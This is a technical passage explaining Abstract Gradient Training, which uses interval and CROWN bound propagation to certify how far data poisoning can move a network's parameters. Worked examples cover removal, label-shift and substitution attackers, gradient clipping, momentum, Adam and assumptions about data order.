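| Loss derivative 2(ŷ − y) | −2.68 | [−3.4, −1.84] | [−4.2, −0.56] |
| Gradient for v | −1.61 | [−3.06, −0.55] | [−5.67, 0] |
| Derivative at h | −2.95 | [−4.08, −1.84] | [−5.04, −0.56] |
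| Slope of ReLU | 1 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| Derivative at the pre-activation | −2.95 | [−4.08, −1.84] | [−5.04, 0] |
| Gradient for w₁ | −5.90 | [−8.16, −3.68] | [−12.6, 0] |
| Gradient for w₂ | −2.95 | [−4.08, −1.84] | [−7.56, 0] |

In the clean column, w₁x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] × 2 = [0.8, 1.2] and w₂x₂ lies in [−0.5, −0.3]. Their sum therefore lies in [0.3, 0.9], so the unit is certainly on. Multiplying by v, which lies in [1, 1.2], gives an output between 0.3 and 1.08, well below the label. All three gradients are negative, so gradient descent on this example raises all three weights, whatever the attacker did earlier.

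The limits are nevertheless too wide. The gradient for v is 2(vh − y)h, in which h occurs twice. For h from 0.3 to 0.9 and v from 1 to 1.2, the gradient lies between −1.98 and −0.98, but the interval calculation returns [−3.06, −0.55], which is two and a half times as wide. This is because the calculation treats the two occurrences of h as independent. It reaches −3.06 by using 0.3 for h in the error and 0.9 for h in the factor that multiplies it.

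In the poisoned column the pre-activation may be as low as −0.15, so the unit may be off. If it is, none of the three weights affects the output and their gradients are all zero, so every upper limit rises to 0. The lower limits come from the cases in which the unit is on. For w₁ the calculation gives a lower limit of −12.6, but the lowest gradient that any allowed combination produces is −10.8. The calculation gives the lower figure because it combines a hidden-unit output of 0 in the forward pass with a slope of 1 in the backward pass and x₁ = 2.5. These values cannot occur together, because the unit outputs at least 0.25 when x₁ is 2.5.

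The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues rules out such contradictions by giving each ReLU unit, for each example and training step, one variable a that is either 0 or 1. If L and U are known limits on the pre-activation ẑ, the constraints

$$\hat z \le z \le \hat z - L(1 - a), \qquad 0 \le z \le U a$$

force z to equal ẑ when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. The same variable serves as the slope in the backward pass, so a unit cannot be off in one pass and on in the other. The constraints need values for L and U before the solver starts, and AGT's intervals can supply them.

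### CROWN with known weights

CROWN reduces the loss of precision in the forward pass by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed it for finished networks with known weights. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. If the pre-activation ẑ lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, then

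$$a \hat z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(\hat z - l) \qquad \text{for any } a \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. A unit that is certainly on or certainly off needs no approximation, because its graph is a straight line over the interval.

To find an upper limit on an output, CROWN starts at the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of hidden units. It replaces each unit by its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's pre-activations, and hence of the units one layer further back. Repeating the substitution layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input alone. If each feature can move by up to ε from x, the largest value of such a function has a simple formula:

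$$\max_{\|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(\Lambda \tilde x + c\big) = \Lambda x + \varepsilon \sum_i |\Lambda_i| + c.$$

For a lower limit the two lines change places.

A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how CROWN can give tighter bounds than IBP. For x in [−1, 1], each unit lies in [0, 1], so IBP gives [0, 2] for the sum. CROWN's upper lines are ½(x + 1) and ½(−x + 1), which add up to 1 because the terms in x cancel. If both units use the same slope α for their lower lines, those lines are αx and −αx, which add up to 0. CROWN therefore gives [0, 1], which is the true range.

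Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN, lets the two lines have different slopes, whereas an earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the same slope for both. Choosing the slopes separately for each unit raised the certified size of a harmless input change by up to 26%. CROWN took about a minute on one CPU core to certify a network of more than 10,000 units.

### CROWN with interval weights

In AGT, the coefficients that CROWN carries back through the layers are products of uncertain weights, so they are intervals too. An upper limit needs the upper line when the coefficient is positive and the lower line when it is negative. If a coefficient's interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, the choice of line is the same as before. If the interval contains zero, the coefficient could have either sign, so neither line gives a valid limit for every possible weight.

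Sosnin and colleagues then use a constant bound for that unit instead of its lines. Suppose the unit's value lies in [0, 1.1] and its coefficient in [−0.1, 0.3]. Its contribution then lies in [−0.11, 0.33], and CROWN adds this interval without tracing the unit back to the input. The bound is still sound, but the unit's contribution can no longer cancel against others as the two halves of |x| did. Small weights are common in neural networks, so even narrow intervals around them can contain zero.

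The formulas printed in the first AGT paper do not quite match this description. They give such a unit a slope of zero and put its constant inside a bracket multiplied by that slope. An implementation that followed them literally would drop the unit's contribution, and the resulting bound could be false. The implementation has to multiply the coefficient's interval by the unit's interval and add the result separately.

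CROWN also takes more computation than IBP. For m layers of n units each, the number of operations per example grows as m²n³ for CROWN and mn² for IBP. With three layers of 100 units, the ratio is 300, ignoring constant factors. Interval weights multiply CROWN's operation count by at most four.

### Why CROWN is not always tighter

With known weights, matrix products can be grouped either way without changing the result. If V is the output layer's weight matrix, W is the hidden layer's, and every ReLU is on, then V(Wx) = (VW)x. Interval matrix products lack this property, so the grouping can change the bounds. IBP multiplies forwards, starting with Wx, and CROWN multiplies backwards, starting with VW. Two tiny networks without ReLUs show that either method can give the tighter bounds.

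In the first network, a single input x in [−1, 1] feeds two units with weights 1 and −1, and the output is their sum, which is always 0. Multiplying backwards gives x a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0, so the result is exact. Multiplying forwards gives each unit a separate interval [−1, 1], and the two intervals add up to [−2, 2].

In the second example, the inputs are 1 and −1, both known. One unit adds them, and the output multiplies the sum by a weight v in [−1, 1], so the output is again always 0. The forward order is exact because it computes the sum, 0, before multiplying by v. The backward order turns v into two coefficients, each in [−1, 1], and ends with [−2, 2]. So the backward order gives tight bounds when the uncertainty is in the inputs but loose bounds when it is in the later weights, a case that does not arise in ordinary CROWN.

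The hand-worked network has both kinds of uncertainty. For the poisoned example, IBP gave an upper limit of 1.62 on the output. CROWN's upper line has slope 1.35/1.5 = 0.9 and gives a limit of 1.647. CROWN's limit is higher because it uses v = 1.2 in the term for x₁ and v = 1 in the negative term for x₂, though v is the same weight in both.

Sosnin and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN by training networks of different depths and widths on the household electricity data and measuring the average width of the parameter intervals after training. CROWN gave narrower intervals for the deeper networks, though IBP could do better for shallow, wide ones. The comparison covers one regression dataset, so it gives little evidence about which network sizes favor each method on other tasks.

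In their other experiments, they computed both IBP and CROWN intervals at each training step and kept the tighter lower and upper limits for each element. This is safe because a value that lies in two intervals also lies in their overlap. The higher lower limit and the lower upper limit may come from different methods, so the overlap can be narrower than either interval. This adds one IBP pass to CROWN, and that pass takes comparatively little compute.

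Sosnin and colleagues write that interval and CROWN bounds both tend to weaken exponentially as layers are added. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also found looser bounds with more hidden layers when they applied AGT to image classifiers. For large language models, they trained only a small classifier on the model's output, so the classifier's inputs were known numbers and none of the language model's own layers had interval weights.

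### Why many classes loosen the bounds, and why the backward pass uses IBP

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but a box of separate intervals cannot express that constraint. If the scores of ten classes each lie in [−1, 1], each probability lies between 0.015 and 0.45. These limits are exact for any one class, but together they allow all ten probabilities to be 0.45, for a total of 4.5. With two classes and the same score range, the upper limits add up to only 1.76.

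Label flips make this worse. Suppose all ten scores are known to be equal, so every probability is 0.1. The loss derivative is then −0.9 for the labeled class and 0.1 for each of the other nine. If the label may flip, the interval for each class is [−0.9, 0.1], and the box contains the impossible case in which all ten derivatives are −0.9. Now suppose a hidden unit feeds all ten scores with weight 1. The derivative that reaches it is the sum of the ten, which is 0 for every label, but IBP returns [−9, 1]. With two classes it would return [−1, 1]. A two-class model can also use a single score, which has only one derivative, so this looseness doesn't arise. Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for multi-class cross-entropy than for regression or two-class problems.

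CROWN could preserve these relations by running through the loss and the backward pass as well, since it can handle any chain of functions that have linear upper and lower bounds. But its linear bounds on softmax are loose. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the linear bounds that earlier work used for transformers, the networks behind most language models. For two classes with both scores in [−1, 1], these linear bounds range from 0 to 1 over the box, while the constant formula gives [0.12, 0.88]. Where the true probability is 0.12, the linear upper bound is still 0.82.

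Sosnin and colleagues, citing that work, write that linear bounds on softmax may be orders of magnitude looser than the constant range [0, 1]. This seems too strong for the linear bounds Wei and colleagues give, because those stay within [0, 1] throughout the box. But learning only that a probability lies between 0 and 1 hardly justifies CROWN's extra computation. ReLU's slope is another obstacle, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and a straight line approximates a jump poorly.

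Sosnin and colleagues got their tightest results by using IBP or CROWN for the forward pass and IBP for the backward pass. Wei and colleagues also derive curved bounds on softmax, which they prove are at least as tight as the linear upper bound. In their numerical tests, the best of these had an average gap about half that of the next best. CROWN cannot carry curved bounds back through the layers, so using them would require solving a convex optimisation problem for each limit on each example's gradient.

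## Bounding a whole training run, update by update

A gradient interval covers one example at one training step. To bound a whole run, AGT combines the intervals for all the examples in a batch into bounds on their average gradient, uses those bounds to update the parameter box, and repeats this for every batch.

### The algorithm

AGT takes the same inputs as ordinary training: the model, the loss, the initial parameters θ₀, the batches in their fixed order and the learning rate α. It also takes the threat model and, if training clips gradients, the clipping level κ. In the first AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues run it alongside ordinary training as follows.

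1. Set the nominal parameters and both ends of the box to θ₀, so that the box is a single point.
2. Take the next batch and update the nominal parameters in the ordinary way.
3. For each example i in the batch, compute limits $g_{L,i}$ and $g_{U,i}$ on its gradient over all parameters in the box. For the bounded attacker, also compute limits $\tilde g_{L,i}$ and $\tilde g_{U,i}$ that allow for a change to the example itself.
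4. Combine these into limits $\bar g_L$ and $\bar g_U$ on the average gradient of the batch, using the rule for the threat model.
5. Update the box:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, \bar g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, \bar g_L.$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training ends, then return the nominal parameters and the box.

All of these quantities have one entry per parameter, and every operation applies to each entry separately. Step 5 subtracts one interval from another, so it subtracts the upper limit to get the new lower limit and the lower limit to get the new upper limit.

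Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, but step 4 needs limits on each example's gradient so that it can find the n examples that matter most. For each parameter, that search takes time proportional to the batch size, and graphics processors handle it well. In timings by Sosnin and colleagues, an iteration took 0.25 seconds with bounds and 0.12 without on the electricity data, 1.6 and 1.1 on MNIST, 53 and 42 for a network that steers a car, and 0.96 and 0.10 on retinal scans. Their usual estimate of less than twice the normal running time was far too low for the retinal scans.

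### From single gradients to the batch average

Each of the three attackers needs a different rule to take the budget into account when bounding the average. The simplest method, which adds up the wide intervals for all the examples and divides by the batch size b, would be sound, but it would ignore the budget by assuming that the attacker has altered every example.

A small batch illustrates all of them. The model is θx with loss (θx − y)², so the gradient is 2x(θx − y), and the batch contains the (x, y) pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4). At θ = 0 the four gradients are −2, −4, −12 and −16, and their average is −8.5. With α = 0.1, an ordinary step moves θ to 0.85.

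**Removal.** Suppose the attacker deletes m examples, where m is at most n. The average of the b − m remaining gradients is no more than the average of the b − m largest gradients in the full batch. Leaving out more of the smallest numbers cannot lower an average, so it is also no more than the average of the b − n largest. Replacing each gradient by its upper limit can only raise that figure. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the lower limit. Writing top and bot for the sum of the k largest and the k smallest entries, the rule is

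$$\bar g_L = \frac{1}{b-n}\, \mathrm{bot}_{\,b-n}\{g_{L,i}\}, \qquad \bar g_U = \frac{1}{b-n}\, \mathrm{top}_{\,b-n}\{g_{U,i}\}.$$

The budget n must be smaller than b, or nothing would be left to average. If one example can disappear from the small batch, the average lies between (−4 − 12 − 16)/3 = −10.67 and (−2 − 4 − 12)/3 = −6.

**Bounded changes.** Let I be a set of exactly n examples that includes all the ones the attacker altered. Such a set exists even if the attacker altered fewer than n, because leaving an example as it was is one of the permitted changes. The sum of the gradients is then at most

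$$\sum_{i \notin I} g_{U,i} + \sum_{i \in I} \tilde g_{U,i} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{b} g_{U,i} + \sum_{i \in I} \big(\tilde g_{U,i} - g_{U,i}\big).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the attacker's choice. The second adds up the extra that each altered example can contribute, so it is largest when I holds the n examples with the largest extras. This gives

$$\bar g_U = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_{U,i} + \mathrm{top}_{\,n}\{\tilde g_{U,i} - g_{U,i}\}\Big), \qquad \bar g_L = \frac{1}{b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_{L,i} + \mathrm{bot}_{\,n}\{\tilde g_{L,i} - g_{L,i}\}\Big).$$

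If the attacker can shift one label in the small batch by up to 0.5, that example's gradient changes by up to x, which is 1 for the first two examples and 2 for the others. The largest possible change is therefore 2, so the sum of the gradients lies between −36 and −32 and their average between −9 and −8. Treating all four labels as altered would bound the average between −10 and −7, an interval three times as wide.

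**Substitution.** Here training clips every gradient, so each new example contributes between −κ and κ. Suppose the attacker replaces m examples. The total is at most the sum of the b − m largest original gradients plus mκ. Replacing more examples cannot lower this limit, because each further replacement exchanges a gradient of at most κ for κ itself. The worst case therefore uses the whole budget:

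$$\bar g_L = \frac{1}{b}\big(\mathrm{bot}_{\,b-n}\{g_{L,i}\} - n\kappa\big), \qquad \bar g_U = \frac{1}{b}\big(\mathrm{top}_{\,b-n}\{g_{U,i}\} + n\kappa\big).$$

With κ = 10, clipping turns the four gradients into −2, −4, −10 and −10. This makes the nominal step smaller, and it ends at 0.65. One substitution can move the average to anywhere between −8.5 and −1.5.

| Attacker, with n = 1 | Average gradient | θ after one step |
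|---|---|---|
| Removes an example | [−10.67, −6] | [0.6, 1.07] |
| Shifts a label by up to 0.5 | [−9, −8] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| Substitutes an example, κ = 10 | [−8.5, −1.5] | [0.15, 0.85] |

Each end of each interval in the table is the result of some real attack, so no narrower interval would be valid. The intervals are this tight because the model has one parameter and the box was still a single point. With more parameters, a rule may pick different examples for different parameters, which no attacker can do, and the box becomes larger than necessary.

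The first AGT paper also lets its strongest attacker add examples without removing any. The substitution rule divides by a fixed batch size, but it still covers these additions if they join existing batches and the other examples stay in their original batches. The rule's upper limit is the average of the b − n largest gradients and n copies of κ. If an attacker adds n examples with gradients equal to κ, the batch average also includes the n smallest gradients, which cannot raise it above that limit.

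Anyone who implements these rules should copy them from the theorems, because the proofs contain errors. In the proof of the substitution rule, both AGT papers sum over all b gradients instead of only the b − n largest, and the later paper repeats the mistake for removal. For two examples with gradients 1 and −1, κ = 1 and n = 1, the printed line gives an upper limit of 0.5 on the average. But replacing the second example with one whose gradient is 1 gives an average of 1, which the theorem allows. The later paper also describes the entries as sorted "by magnitude", which has to mean by signed value. For example, the two largest of −5, 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, even though −5 has the greatest absolute value.

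### Why arbitrary new data requires clipping

Without clipping, a single new example can have a gradient of any size. In the small batch, an example with x = 1 and a label of one billion has a gradient of minus two billion at θ = 0. After averaging over four examples and multiplying by the learning rate, the update moves θ to about 50 million. A larger label would move θ further, so no finite interval contains every outcome.

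Cross-entropy loss still allows unbounded gradients. Its derivative with respect to each output score stays between −1 and 1, but a weight's gradient is also proportional to the activation it multiplies, and an attacker who can choose any features can make that activation as large as they like.

The problem disappears if the data has natural limits, such as pixels that must lie between 0 and 1. The substitution attacker is then a bounded attacker who can change each value to anything in the permitted range, so interval arithmetic gives finite bounds without clipping. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method similarly requires substitutes to come from a bounded region of feature space. For AGT they chose clipping, which works for any data and usually gives a much tighter bound than allowing for the worst possible image.

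Training must clip each example's gradient before averaging. Many training programs clip only the averaged gradient, which prevents very large steps but protects poorly against poisoning. One extreme example could move the clipped average from −κ to κ, however many clean examples the batch contains. If each gradient is clipped first, replacing n examples in a batch of b changes the average by at most 2nκ/b at fixed parameters, so a larger batch reduces the attacker's influence. When Sosnin and colleagues trained on 3,000 half-moons points in one batch, with κ = 0.5 and an initial learning rate of 3, one substitution could change each parameter by at most 3 × 2 × 0.5/3,000 = 0.001 in the first step.

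When a gradient's ℓ2 length exceeds a limit C, training methods that protect privacy usually scale the whole gradient down to length C, which preserves its direction. AGT instead clips each component to the range from −κ to κ, which can change the direction. With a limit of 1, scaling turns the gradient (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), while AGT's clipping turns it into (1, 1).

Sosnin and colleagues chose clipping by component because it suits intervals better than scaling does. Clipping is a non-decreasing function of one number, so AGT only has to clip the two ends of an interval, and the result is exact for that component. Scaling makes every component depend on the length of the whole gradient, so its interval version would have to divide by an uncertain length that involves all the parameters. A box would also lose most of the benefit of scaling. A gradient of length at most C can have any one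 component equal to C but not all of them at once, whereas the smallest box around all such gradients includes points where every component equals C.

The guarantee applies only if training uses the clipping, including in the nominal run. Clipping is optional for attackers who remove examples or make bounded changes, but it can still tighten the bounds because clipping both ends of an interval never widens it.

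A small κ keeps the box small even against an attacker who controls all the training data. If n equals b, the substitution rule gives [−κ, κ] at every step, so after T steps no parameter can be further than αTκ from its starting value. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker rely on this when they use AGT to bound how much worse a model performs on new data than on its training data. Their method includes a run in which every training example is replaceable, and the resulting box must be finite. In one of their half-moons experiments, with 200 steps, a learning rate of 0.05 and a clipping level of 0.1, no dataset could move a parameter by more than 1. When they trained classifiers on the outputs of language models, smaller clipping levels gave tighter bounds. But clipping also slows or distorts ordinary learning. In the small batch, it cut the nominal step from 0.85 to 0.65.

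### Why the box remains valid

Let θₜ(D̃) be the parameters after t updates on a dataset D̃ in T(D). Sosnin and colleagues prove by induction on t that the box after t updates contains θₜ(D̃) for every such dataset.

Every run starts from the same initial parameters, and the initial box contains only that point, so the claim holds for t = 0.

Now suppose it holds after t − 1 updates, and pick any D̃ in T(D). Since the order of the data is fixed, batch t of D̃ is the nominal batch with at most n examples altered, removed or replaced. By assumption the current parameters θₜ₋₁(D̃) lie in the box, so each example's gradient at those parameters lies within the limits from step 3 of the algorithm. The aggregation rule then guarantees that the average gradient ḡ of this batch satisfies $\bar g_L \le \bar g \le \bar g_U$. Since α is not negative,

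$$\theta_L - \alpha \bar g_U \;\le\; \theta_{t-1}(\tilde D) - \alpha \bar g \;\le\; \theta_U - \alpha \bar g_L.$$

The middle expression is θₜ(D̃), and the outer expressions are the ends of the new box. D̃ could have been any dataset in T(D), so the claim holds after t updates. Repeating the argument for each update shows that the final box is a valid parameter bound.

The proof requires only that the gradient limits be sound and that every run make the same number of updates. The loss need not be convex, and training need not converge. The learning rate may change during training if it follows the same schedule in every run. Sosnin and colleagues used a rate that decays as α/(1 + ηt), where η sets the speed of the decay. The nominal parameters always lie in the box because the unaltered dataset belongs to T(D).

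### Two updates by hand

The second step uses the same small batch with one shifted label, since training uses the full batch each time. It starts from the box [0.8, 0.9] that the first step produced, so the gradient bounds for the unaltered examples are now intervals.

| Example (x, y) | Gradient | Limits for θ in [0.8, 0.9] | Extra from a label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2θ − 2 | [−0.4, −0.2] | ±1 |
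| (1, 2) | 2θ − 4 | [−2.4, −2.2] | ±1 |
| (2, 3) | 8θ − 12 | [−5.6, −4.8] | ±2 |
| (2, 4) | 8θ − 16 | [−9.6, −8.8] | ±2 |

The lower limits add up to −18 and the upper limits to −16. The largest extra contribution is 2 in either direction, so the sum lies in [−20, −14] and the average in [−5, −3.5]. The update is

$$\theta_L = 0.8 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 1.15, \qquad \theta_U = 0.9 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4.$$

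The exact range is easy to find here, because the average gradient on clean data is 5θ − 8.5. Let s between −1 and 1 measure the effect of the label shift on each step, with s = 1 for a shift of +0.5 on an example with x = 2. The first step ends at θ = 0.85 + 0.05s. The second ends at

$$0.5\,(0.85 + 0.05s) + 0.85 + 0.05s = 1.275 + 0.075s,$$

so the reachable range is [1.2, 1.35], with the nominal run at 1.275. AGT's interval contains this range but is 0.25 wide instead of 0.15, because its lower end combines the starting point θ = 0.8 with a gradient computed at θ = 0.9.

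The same calculation for an attacker who removes one example starts from the box [0.6, 1.07] and ends with [0.77, 1.77]. Retraining without each example in turn gives final values of 1.49, 1.40, 1.17 and 0.96. The interval contains all four but is almost twice as wide as the range from 0.96 to 1.49.

### Momentum

Plain gradient descent uses each batch's gradient once and then forgets it. With momentum, training keeps a running total m of past gradients, in which older ones gradually fade, and moves the parameters by that total:

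$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \bar g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, m_t.$$

The constant μ lies between 0 and 1, often at 0.9, and m starts at zero. To cover momentum, AGT has to keep a second box, for m. Both coefficients in the first equation are positive, so the limits update separately:

$$m_L \leftarrow \mu\, m_L + \bar g_L, \qquad m_U \leftarrow \mu\, m_U + \bar g_U.$$

The parameter update now uses the limits on m instead of those on the average gradient, but is otherwise the same. The same induction now proves that the two boxes contain θₜ(D̃) and mₜ(D̃) for every dataset D̃ in T(D). The aggregation rules do not change, since momentum acts only after the averaging.

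In the label-shift example with μ = 0.9, the first step again gives [0.8, 0.9], and m lies in [−9, −8]. At the second step m lies in

$$0.9 \times [-9, -8] + [-5, -3.5] = [-13.1, -10.7],$$

so θ lies in [1.87, 2.21]. The exact range is [1.92, 2.16].

Momentum also prolongs the effect of loose gradient limits. If the limits on one batch's average gradient are w apart, they widen the parameter box by αw in that step, by αμw in the next, and so on, approaching a total of αw/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, that total is ten times the widening in plain gradient descent. The batch's true gradient also has ten times the effect, so a fair comparison would use a learning rate ten times as large for plain gradient descent.

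### Adam

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed the Adam optimiser in 2014, and *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (2025) describes it as presumably the most popular method of its kind. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed:

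$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\, \bar g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_2)\, \bar g_t^{\,2},$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1 - \beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1 - \beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + c}.$$

Both averages start at zero, and the divisions in the second line correct for that. Tian and Shen (2026), in *When Gradient Disagreement Improves Prediction in Looped Networks*, use the usual values, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and c = 10⁻⁸. The equation for v squares the average gradient of the batch rather than averaging the squares of individual gradients, as *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis* (2026) makes explicit. The limits $\bar g_L$ and $\bar g_U$ from the aggregation rules are therefore enough to bound v.

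The limits on m follow as they did for momentum:

$$m_L \leftarrow \beta_1 m_L + (1 - \beta_1)\, \bar g_L, \qquad m_U \leftarrow \beta_1 m_U + (1 - \beta_1)\, \bar g_U.$$

For the square, the upper limit q_U is the larger of $\bar g_L^{\,2}$ and $\bar g_U^{\,2}$. The lower limit q_L is the smaller of the two if both ends of the gradient interval have the same sign, and 0 if the interval contains zero. Then

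$$v_L \leftarrow \beta_2 v_L + (1 - \beta_2)\, q_L, \qquad v_U \leftarrow \beta_2 v_U + (1 - \beta_2)\, q_U.$$

Dividing by the known constants 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ gives limits on m̂ and v̂. Since the square root is an increasing function, the denominator lies between

$$d_L = \sqrt{\hat v_L} + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_U = \sqrt{\hat v_U} + c.$$

Dividing by an interval that contains zero would give no finite limits. Here v̂_L is never negative and c is positive, so d_L is at least c and the division is safe. The quotient is largest when a positive numerator meets the smallest denominator or a negative numerator meets the largest one. Its limits are therefore

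$$a_U = \begin{cases} \hat m_U / d_L & \text{if } \hat m_U \ge 0,\\ \hat m_U / d_U & \text{if } \hat m_U < 0, \end{cases} \qquad a_L = \begin{cases} \hat m_L / d_U & \text{if } \hat m_L \ge 0,\\ \hat m_L / d_L & \text{if } \hat m_L < 0. \end{cases}$$

The lower bound on θ then changes from θ_L to θ_L − αa_U, and the upper bound from θ_U to θ_U − αa_L. The induction needs three boxes, for θ, m and v, but otherwise works as before.

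These limits are sound but can be very loose. In the label-shift example, Adam almost cancels the effect of the poisoning, but the computed intervals are still wide. The first average gradient lies in [−9, −8]. After the corrections, m̂ equals that gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so the true quotient is −1 for every dataset in T(D), apart from the negligible effect of c, and Adam moves θ to 0.1. The interval calculation treats the numerator and denominator as unrelated, so it gives a quotient between −9/8 and −8/9 and puts θ in [0.089, 0.113]. After the second step it puts θ in [0.177, 0.226], while every permitted label shift leads to a value between 0.1997 and 0.1999.

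A gradient interval that contains zero is worse. If the first average gradient lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the lower limit on the denominator is c = 10⁻⁸, so the quotient's limits are plus and minus ten million. The constant c keeps these limits finite, but they are too wide to be useful.

There is a simple remedy, because m and v come from the same gradients. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of the squares, gives

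$$m_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{(1 - \beta_1)^2}{(1 - \beta_2)\,(1 - \beta_1^2/\beta_2)}\; v_t \qquad \text{if } \beta_1^2 < \beta_2.$$

With the usual values, the fraction is about 52.9, so |mₜ| is at most 7.3√vₜ. At these values, the corrections for starting at zero only reduce the ratio |mₜ|/√vₜ, and so does c. Adam's quotient therefore always lies in [−7.3, 7.3], and AGT can intersect its own interval with this one at every step.

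This limit holds for any gradients, so under Adam the parameters stay in a finite region even with arbitrary new data and no clipping. With α = 0.001, a thousand steps can't move any parameter by more than about 7.3. For most networks, such a box would be far too large to certify anything, and it grows with every step. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* settles the harder question of whether Adam's parameters stay bounded however long training lasts, but only for a simple class of quadratic problems. AGT doesn't depend on the answer because it bounds a run of fixed length.

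### Has anyone used AGT with these optimisers?

In the first AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues say that their framework applies to any first-order training algorithm, including those with momentum or adaptive moments. The later paper makes the same claim and gives Adam as an example. Both papers present the details only for plain stochastic gradient descent, which the later one says is "to simplify our exposition". The later paper also omits division from its list of interval operations and says that the analysis will not need it, which is true for plain gradient descent but not for Adam.

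The derivations above support the claim as far as soundness goes, but the published experiments do not test it. For every dataset, the two papers list the number of epochs, the learning rate, its decay and the batch size, and the later one adds the clipping level, but neither lists a momentum coefficient or any setting for Adam. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's settings for their half-moons ablations likewise include a learning rate and a clipping level but no momentum. So these papers do not measure how quickly the box would grow with momentum or Adam, and the two-step example suggests that the simple interval version would be much too loose for Adam.

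## What the learning algorithm must satisfy

The proof that AGT's box is valid compares training runs that differ only in their data. Sosnin and colleagues therefore assume that the data order and initial parameters are fixed, and that the attacker cannot influence hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of updates). They add in a footnote that the framework can relax all three assumptions, but that this requires more computation and loosens the bounds. The proof also relies on other conditions, and common training methods violate several of them.

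### The order of the data

The proof's step from one batch to the next depends on the order of the data, because batch t of an altered dataset must be the nominal batch with at most n examples altered, removed or replaced. If an attack also moved clean examples between batches, entire batches could differ and the aggregation rules would not apply.

Deleting a single example can change the contents of nearly every batch. Many training programs shuffle by generating a random permutation of the N positions from a seed, and the same seed usually gives an unrelated permutation when there are N − 1 examples. If a developer deletes a record and reruns such a program on the shorter file, the removal certificate does not cover the new run. Storing the original order and skipping the missing example avoids this problem.

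Training orders that depend on the data are harder to handle. Some developers put texts of similar length in the same batch, and others train on easy examples first. If batches are based on length, an attacker who lengthens one text can push other texts into different batches.

To relax the assumption, Sosnin and colleagues suggest taking the largest and smallest gradients over the entire dataset instead of over each batch. A tighter version uses the fact that a batch contains b different examples. For clean data, its average gradient must satisfy

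$$\frac{1}{b}\, \mathrm{bot}_{\,b}\{g_{L,i}\}_{i=1}^{N} \;\le\; \bar g \;\le\; \frac{1}{b}\, \mathrm{top}_{\,b}\{g_{U,i}\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

whatever the order. For the bounded attacker, the upper limit also needs the n largest extras in the dataset, divided by b, and the lower limit needs the n smallest.

Not knowing the batch order can make the bounds much less precise. In the four-example dataset used earlier, the gradients at θ = 0 are −2, −4, −12 and −16. With batches of two in that order, the first average gradient is −3, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.3. If the order is unknown, the average can be anywhere from −14 to −3, so θ lies between 0.3 and 1.4 after one step, even without poisoning. Each step also requires gradient bounds for all N examples instead of one batch. With 60,000 examples and batches of 1,000, that is sixty times as many bounds per step.

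Full-batch training avoids the problem because every update uses every example. Sosnin and colleagues trained on MNIST with all 60,000 images in one batch, so their run needs no assumption about order.

Training can include other random choices if they don't depend on the data and are the same in every run. For example, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If the program fixes those choices by step and position in the batch, each example passes through a known smaller network, and interval arithmetic works as before. The same applies to random crops of images, although the analysis must also carry any uncertainty in the pixels through the crop.

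### The starting point

The induction begins with a box that contains only the initial parameters θ₀. A certificate for one random initialisation therefore does not cover a run with a different seed, even on identical data. The certificate also fails if the scale of the initial weights depends on the training data, because the attacker can then influence θ₀.

Starting from a box that contains every possible θ₀ solves this and leaves the rest of the induction unchanged. The later AGT paper writes its initial condition in this general form. However, AGT tends to widen whatever box it starts with.

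With full batches, the four-example dataset has an average gradient of 5θ − 8.5, so each clean update with a learning rate of 0.1 replaces θ by 0.5θ + 0.85. If θ₀ lies anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1], the true range after one step is [0.8, 0.9], half as wide as the starting interval. AGT gives [0.7, 1.0], which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting interval, because it treats θ and its gradient as unrelated. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.0002 wide, while AGT's interval is 11.5 wide.

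Representing each initial weight as an interval suits small uncertainties, such as the rounding of a stored model. Covering every random initialisation of a neural network would require wide intervals around zero for almost every weight, which would probably make the bounds useless.

### Settings, stopping times and clipping

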